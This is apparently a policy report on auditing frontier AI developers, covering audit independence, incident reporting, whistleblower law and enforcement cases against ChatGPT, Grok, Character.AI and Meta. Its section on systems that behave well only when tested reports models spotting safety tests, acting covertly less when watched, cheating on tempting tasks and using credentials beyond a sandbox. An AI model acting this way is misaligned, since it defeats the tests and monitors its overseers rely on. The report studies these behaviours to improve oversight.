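California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53, but legislators there proposed two other approaches in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general approve private organisations that certify developers' safety, and would give certified developers some legal protection. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that neither California nor New York required independent audits when Illinois enacted its law in July 2026.

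State approval could keep out incompetent certifiers, but developers could still look for the most lenient one on the approved list. They would have more reason to do so if a certificate brought legal protection. A register of auditors has the same limitation. Gujarat already certified its auditors and could remove them, but their behaviour changed in response to a package of measures that included random assignment and backchecks.

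### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, give an internal team the power to check that monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

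Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree on an easy scope. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually become law. They know more than anyone about how their systems work, but they also share an interest in standards that all six can pass.

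Under the accord, external auditors report to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes what they find. That could be useful inside a well-run company, but it does much less for buyers, who need to see the auditors' conclusions. Neither Business Standard nor Hindustan Times mentions a duty to publish them.

A company that tells customers an independent auditor approved its safeguards could still face a deception charge if the auditor saw only a slide presentation.

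### METR inside Anthropic

METR has come closer than most outside groups to auditing a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In 2026, METR reviewed more of Anthropic's risk reports and tested the company's system for monitoring its agents.

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic gave METR internal data on unreleased models and let it interview employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's staff disagreed about some of the details. Outsiders couldn't have made the same estimate from public models alone.

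The study could help outsiders judge whether Anthropic was keeping to its safety framework, though it didn't audit whether the company's safeguards worked. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that from her reading of the report, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the framework.

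Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could increase the danger by helping other companies speed up.

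This is a good reason to keep a method for speeding up AI development out of a public report, but not to withhold it from a regulator that can keep secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then tell the public whether the withheld material supported the auditor's conclusion.

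METR had already accepted significant limits in an earlier project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies could withdraw partway through and redact any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sent companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but didn't ask for their approval. METR may have needed to accept these terms to get companies to take part, but readers can't tell how much the companies removed. METR could fix this by marking every redaction, even when it can't explain what was there.

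METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations and relies on donations. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. An evaluator that depends on a company for access could worry about losing it after a harsh report. METR's record suggests that it will publish unwelcome findings, such as the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The report on Anthropic is more ambiguous evidence, because it came out just before the company's planned stock market listing and investors may have liked reading that its models were improving faster.

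Anthropic has separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which it calls embedded evaluation. McCandlish said METR's study began well before this commitment and isn't part of it. An embedded evaluator could watch the company decide whether to release a model, while an auditor who arrives months later has to reconstruct the decision from documents. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them. The arrangement will be much stronger if Anthropic can't dismiss the evaluators for an unfavourable finding or veto what they publish.

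### Can audits work with so few auditors and no settled standard?

Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those people own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other experts take part if they disclosed their shares. They would also let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor. These exceptions are sensible while experts are scarce, if those with conflicts of interest don't write the conclusions.

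Auditors may also depend too much on a few clients. In other industries, a common warning sign is a single client paying more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, each paying the same, would need at least ten clients to stay within 10% or seven to stay within 15%. There may not be enough large developers for several firms to have that many clients each. Audit firms could take other work to reduce their dependence, but they couldn't sell consulting to the developers they audit.

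The shortage is less serious for simple factual claims. An auditor doesn't need to be a leading AI researcher to compare a list of tests with a list of monitoring records. Security firms already know how to attack networks, and accounting firms know how to trace who approved a decision. Specialists could focus on questions that need them, such as whether a test for biological weapons risk was realistic.

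The lack of a settled safety standard is a bigger problem. If nobody agrees on how to show that a model is safe, an auditor can't honestly certify that it is. A premature standard could also reward companies for running outdated tests. But even without a settled standard, an auditor can check whether a developer kept its own promises, as Illinois will require. The auditor can also report separately that a promise was too weak to matter. Auditors would still need common rules for their own conduct. Brundage and colleagues point to AEF-1, an early standard that requires AI evaluators to disclose financial conflicts.

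### Can developers protect their secrets?

An auditor with deep access could leak a valuable training method or expose the model's weights to thieves. The danger is greater if the same firm audits several rivals. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

Companies negotiating mergers handle similar risks by letting a small team examine sensitive records in a controlled environment and keeping that team out of decisions where the information would give them an advantage. An AI auditor could likewise work on the developer's premises, using a monitored computer, and take away only its conclusions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

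These methods reduce the risk of leaks but don't remove it, so how much access an auditor gets should depend on what it is checking. An auditor may need the training code to find a hidden training run, but only a few logs to show that a monitor was switched off.

### Who should pay?

Capture is the danger that auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. It can happen without bribery, because an auditor can learn which clients hire it again. Brundage and colleagues would ban payments that depend on the audit's result, but they recognise that a ban isn't enough if the auditor still hopes for future work. They called for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, and AAL-3, as they describe it, requires someone other than the developer to pay.

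A state could adapt the Gujarat design by charging every large developer a fee, assigning auditors from a qualified list and paying them from the common fund. With perhaps ten large developers, a second team should repeat a random 20% of the tests in every audit rather than repeat two audits in full and leave the other eight unchecked. If an auditor had invented five results, the second team would have about a 67% chance of repeating at least one of them, and if the auditor had invented ten, about an 89% chance.

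Random assignment might send an auditor to a company whose systems it doesn't understand, so the state would have to choose among auditors with the right skills. Officials could also become too friendly with the industry and fill the state's list of auditors with lenient firms. But critics could examine that list because it would be public, whereas a developer can reject a strict auditor in private. If Alston & Bird reads the RAISE Act correctly, New York's new AI office can already charge developers fees. If the legislature let the office spend some of that money on auditors, the state could test a version of the Gujarat system on companies that now hire their own.

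## Systems that behave well only when tested

Even an honest auditor with full access can reach the wrong conclusion if a system behaves differently during testing. Volkswagen sold hundreds of thousands of diesel cars in the United States that did this, and regulators certified them for years before anyone noticed.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Carmakers need a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for every vehicle they sell in the country, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. In the standard laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The EPA found that Volkswagen's software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. If the wheels are turning fast and nobody is steering, the car is probably on rollers.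 When the software detected a test, it turned the emissions controls fully on, and it weakened them in normal driving. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests in California. That work led the EPA and California to discover the software, according to Automotive Fleet. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators said they wouldn't certify its 2016 models.

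In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. The next year it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. American courts sent two employees to prison.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers it would add tests for software that detects when a car is being tested, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reported. The EU began requiring on-road tests for new types of car in September 2017. It first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, to give carmakers time to redesign them. It later cut this to 1.43 times, which still allowed for errors in portable measuring equipment. On-road results are harder to compare than laboratory results because they vary with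 traffic and weather, but a car can't pass an on-road test by recognising the laboratory.

### A product that learns to recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but there is no public evidence that an AI developer has deliberately taught a released model to recognise safety tests. Models seem to acquire the ability in training, from text that describes AI tests and from practice on tasks scored automatically by computer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites research in which, after training meant only to improve its abilities, OpenAI's o3 model began to reason about how it would be graded.

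Volkswagen committed fraud because its staff knew what the software did. A developer that publishes good test results without knowing that its model recognised the tests has made an honest mistake, though the FTC could still find the claim deceptive. But a developer can no longer plead ignorance once it measures test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites reports of such awareness from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

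An AI model that behaves well only when tested is harder to fix than Volkswagen's emissions software. Investigators could find the code that detected emissions tests, and the company could remove it. A model has no line of code that detects tests, so a developer has to retrain the model or build more realistic tests.

### How researchers measure it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can measure how often that reasoning mentions a test. This gives a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. The rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Li and colleagues.

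Researchers can also show a model the record of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Li and colleagues tried this with 12 models, using 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar abilities in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

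Li and colleagues treat these scores as a maximum, since a model that can't spot a test when asked probably won't notice one unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on where the real records come from. In one of their experiments, every model rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a careless choice of records can change which model looks most aware.

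Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a simple classifier to detect signs of a test in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that this worked on all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. The result shows that the information is present in the models, but not that it affects their behavior.

### Do models behave better when they recognise a test?

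In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published an experiment that trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding a mistake from the user. In their tests, covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run, and the researchers found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested than when they believed they weren't. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at spotting tests.

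According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

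The improvement could be real, or Mythos 5.2 could have recognised more of the scenarios as tests. Anthropic also looked inside its models for signs that test awareness had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, at 3.3%, with about the same awareness as Mythos 5.1. This suggests that awareness isn't the whole explanation, though the sandbox and awareness figures come from different tests.

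In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, outside researcher peralice (2026) reports a much clearer effect. The researcher gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence telling them it was a test. Adding the sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% but barely affected Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers one artificial task, so it can't show how often Fable 5.2 cheats real users.

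OpenAI found that models can also behave worse when tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test measured whether a model respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

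The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the genuine warning for a trick. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results a lot. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and OpenAI was studying its own models.

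The evidence doesn't show that models always behave better when tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites work in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they did when they didn't mention one. If nobody knows whether testing makes a model look better or worse, readers can't correct a system card by assuming that the model is somewhat worse than it looks. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

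More realistic tests help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory. UK AISI, a British government body, had made the simulation realistic enough that models couldn't reliably tell ordinary tasks inside it from real use. But it reported that models, when asked, could still pick out the safety tests by what the tasks involved. The institute later said it couldn't rule out that newer Claude models had behaved differently because they were aware of the tests.

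### What a developer can honestly claim

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 tests, so its developer reports a rate of 1%. If the model recognised that it was being tested in 800 of them and behaved perfectly in those, all 10 failures came from the other 200, and it might misbehave 5% of the time in real use. If it recognised 950, the figure would be 20%.

A developer whose model misbehaved in 1% of tests can honestly report that result, but it needs evidence from real use before claiming that the model misbehaves 1% of the time. Even the test result could mislead customers if an advertisement left out that the model may be able to detect tests, because they would reasonably take the result as a guide to how the product behaves.

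Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of test awareness beside safety results. A system card should also describe how the model's behaviour changed when it recognised a test, and how the results compare with real use. The effect on behaviour matters most, since a model that recognises every test but behaves the same regardless poses no problem. cheema mainly criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving little or no estimate of this effect. In Anthropic's defence, readers know about the problem largely because Anthropic measured it and published the result.

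A developer has one good reason to withhold some details. Future models may learn from published descriptions how earlier models recognized a test, which would make the next version of the test less reliable. The developer can publish the rates and show the details to an auditor or regulator.

A developer should also revise its claims when new evidence contradicts its tests. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests.

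### Records of real use

Checking what a model does for its users is the closest equivalent to driving a car on the road. Real use also reveals rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 5,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of catching it, while a million real tasks would include about ten cases.

Those cases help only if somebody notices them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that its monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block an action make it harder to learn what the model would have done without them. OpenAI's researchers also use models differently from customers, so its internal records may not predict what happens outside the company. The records also belong to the developer, which can't simply publish people's conversations.

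OpenAI also replays old conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed about as much test awareness in these replays as in real use. Where the frequency of a type of misbehaviour had changed by at least half, the replays predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases. This gives a developer better evidence before release than an artificial test does. But when a model uses tools, OpenAI has to simulate the tools' replies, and inconsistencies in them can reveal to the model that the situation isn't real.

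### Mandatory incident reports

Incident reports give the state some information that a developer might prefer to keep private. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

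SB 53's reporting requirement covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and any harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this significantly increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is sensible because a developer would otherwise have to report its own successful tests, but a developer could be tempted to describe a real incident as part of a test.

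State officials interpret the threshold as too high to cover even the attack on Hugging Face. Developers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. California won't start publishing annual summaries of reported incidents until 2027, and the summaries won't name the companies, so the public can't yet judge how well the system works.

### Researchers and victims

Outside researchers have less reason to protect a developer than its staff do, and they may try things its own testers didn't think of. The researchers in West Virginia didn't need Volkswagen's permission to measure its cars. AI researchers can similarly test a public chatbot, as peralice did, but the developer can close their accounts. They also can't examine a model that a company uses only internally, and they don't know how often other users encounter the failures they find.

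Victims can notice incidents involving internal models, as Hugging Face did. But they see only the damage to their own systems, and they can't report attacks they don't detect.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what outsiders can't see, such as a skipped test or an internal finding that contradicts a public claim, but they have often had a lot to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about weren't illegal.

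| | California, SB 53 | EU reporting channel | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a professional connection to an AI provider, including contractors and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Suspected breaches of the EU AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a specific danger |
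| Protection from retaliation | Since 1 January 2026 | Since 2 August 2026 | None unless Congress passes it |

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, which helps because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 might not have protected her even if her account is accurate, because child safety mostly falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

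SB 53 also wouldn't protect a marketing employee who reports an advertisement they know is false, because managing catastrophic risk isn't part of their job. California's general whistleblower law could protect them if they reasonably believed that the advertisement was illegal.

The EU channel, which the AI Office opened in November 2025, covers more people. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). For the first eight months, though, the Commission warned users that the law didn't protect them from retaliation if they broke a confidentiality agreement (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool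 for AI Act*). Members of the public have a separate complaints form, but they must identify themselves to use it (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

Little is publicly known about how often people have used either system. California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures every year from 2027. A low number could mean that developers are behaving well or that their employees are afraid to report problems.

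Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. In October, three House members introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at any company under the FTC's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The House bill would suit deception cases better than SB 53 does, because it isn't limited to safety staff or catastrophic risks.

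According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would also protect whistleblowers, but it would override state rules on AI development for three years. Depending on its final wording, the bill could replace parts of SB 53. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

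Whistleblowers are most useful when someone inside the company knows that a claim is false. Volkswagen's engineers knew that their software was designed to cheat emissions tests, but an AI developer's staff may believe test results that their model produced only because it detected the test.

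## When enforcement changed the product

Regulators, courts and bereaved families have pushed several technology companies to change their products. Some acted within days, while others resisted for years. Outsiders have tested only some of these changes, so it can be hard to tell whether a product became safer or the company only described it differently.

### Blocking ChatGPT and Grok

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power under EU privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on the data, hadn't properly informed people and didn't check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a breach had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026). OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and the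 Garante listed what the company had to do to restore it.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data and given Europeans a form to object to their data being used in training. It had also added a screen asking Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission. Anyone could check that the explanation and the form existed. But the age screen didn't verify anyone's age, so a ten-year-old could click the same button as an adult. The Garante also told OpenAI to plan a proper age check.

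The punishment took much longer and didn't last. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis" and for failing to inform users, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media (Lewis Silkin, *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again*, 2025). OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the period.

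The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI no longer had to pay the fine or run the campaign. The court held that Italy had no authority to judge the company, but didn't clear it of the violations. EU privacy law normally puts the regulator in a company's home country in charge. OpenAI had no office in the EU in March 2023 and later opened one in Ireland.

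Governments used the same kind of pressure in January 2026 over the sexualised pictures people were making with Grok, and limiting the feature to paying users didn't satisfy them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. On 14 January, four days after the first block, X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same day and soon sent xAI a formal demand to stop. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within weeks, after the company promised more safeguards.

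Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. The company had largely stopped Grok's public account on X from posting such images, but the chatbot still often produced them, even when the reporters said the person hadn't consented.

A company loses users every day its service is blocked, so it has a strong reason to act quickly. But the block also cuts off people who use the service harmlessly, which puts pressure on the regulator to accept a promise instead of waiting for a test.

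### Character.AI removes a feature

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. She accused it of acting negligently, selling a defective product and deceiving consumers. The company announced new warnings and then a separate model for teenagers. More families sued, Texas's attorney general opened an investigation, and the FTC demanded that Character.AI and six other companies explain how they test chatbots that children use.

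In October 2025 Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It attributed the decision to news reports and to questions from regulators. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

The ban came 13 months after the first lawsuit, but it was drastic and easy to check. A tester can register as a 15-year-old and see whether a chat opens, while judging whether a model behaves better with teenagers takes thousands of conversations. Children who claim to be adults are harder to stop, so the ban works only as well as the company's age checks.

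### OpenAI's parental controls

OpenAI kept its teenage users and gave their parents more control. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in August 2025, and within days the company announced parental controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then wrote to the company about "serious concerns" over safety. They had unusual leverage because they could complicate or perhaps halt OpenAI's restructuring, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*. They set no technical standard, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said, "We leave it to them for the how".

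Later that month Bonta met Sam Altman and said he was "encouraged" and found Altman "authentically committed", according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*. OpenAI launched the controls on 29 September, about five weeks after the lawsuit. Parents could link their account to their child's, change the child's settings and receive alerts about serious danger.

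An executive's sincerity in a meeting is poor evidence that an alert will reach a parent. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the alerts that November. The alerts took 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive, and some never came, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it advertised as having stronger built-in protections. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) checks this change much better than most of these changes have been checked, because its testers ran the same prompts before and after the launch. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for referring the user to help.

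| ChatGPT's response to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a particular kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of the resources counted | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance. On depression prompts, they fell from 63% to 3%. But referrals for drug use rose from 4% to 58%, and clinicians judged much of the advice sound. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a teenager with disordered eating a minimum calorie target. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not explain every difference.

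The dispute over parental alerts is less settled. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents, then wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alert came. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that most of the testing may have finished too early, according to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026). If so, many of the missing alerts are weak evidence of how the system works once it is active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for longer than three hours. Separate results for those accounts would help settle the dispute.

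OpenAI's reply also shows that its help page didn't tell parents about the three-hour delay until after the company reviewed the findings. A parent who links an account because of a frightening evening needs to know about that delay. An older test account showed some sign of improvement, with two alerts arriving within an hour. The two alerts that testers received before the launch had taken three hours and three days.

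Some of the protections made little difference in practice. OpenAI's rules for the teen version say ChatGPT shouldn't encourage emotional dependence. But when testers wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same words it had used before the launch. Parents can also set study hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor a child instead of doing the homework. But a child can get around this by deleting "@study" from a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment in the test.

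According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users who state that they are 13 to 17 go into the teen version automatically. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds told ChatGPT that they were 13, and it acknowledged this but never switched them. OpenAI could say that it meant the age a user gives at registration, but a parent could reasonably take the sentence to include an age given in a chat.

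Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk for under-18s, a worse rating than the "High Risk" it gave ChatGPT in October 2025. OpenAI says the testing doesn't reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* notes that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests. That funding makes a bias against OpenAI less likely.

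### Facebook breaks its consent order

Facebook's case shows how little an outside check can achieve if the auditor examines the wrong things. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. The consent order, final in August 2012, required no payment from Facebook. It banned the company from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

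The accounting firm PwC judged the controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Journalists and a whistleblower revealed the scale of this to the public in 2018.

In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends despite the friends' privacy settings. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, without admitting the allegations. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally. Facebook said the agreement would require it to fundamentally change how it worked.

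The new assessor did find gaps in the privacy programme, and the FTC cited them in 2023 when it accused the company, now called Meta, of breaking the new order. Meta called the accusation a political stunt. The penalty and the stronger order didn't end the dispute, but the outside assessor was at least reporting problems. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

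### Meta's child-safety settlement

Meta's August 2026 settlement is much more specific about the product. The states sued in October 2023, alleging that Meta designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked and misled the public about the risks. They relied on state consumer protection laws and the federal children's privacy law. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and eight days later the judge approved a settlement with 51 attorneys general. Meta denied the allegations.

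Under-18s will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can loosen either. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. A teenager who has used up the limit on short videos could therefore keep watching long ones for the rest of the evening. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce the limits, so nobody can yet say whether they work.

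The age checks have numerical targets. Within a year, a tool that Meta buys from another company may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults, and no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds. For Meta's own tools, the first-year limits are 7% and 14%. Accredited outside testers must measure the results every year.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, praised these targets because Meta "should be measured on effectiveness, not effort" (The Korea Times, *Time limits, midnight cutoff*, 2026). He objected mainly that the agreement lets Meta define harm. A company can enforce a two-hour limit perfectly and still fill the two hours with distressing videos. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worries instead that strict age checks will intrude on every user's privacy.

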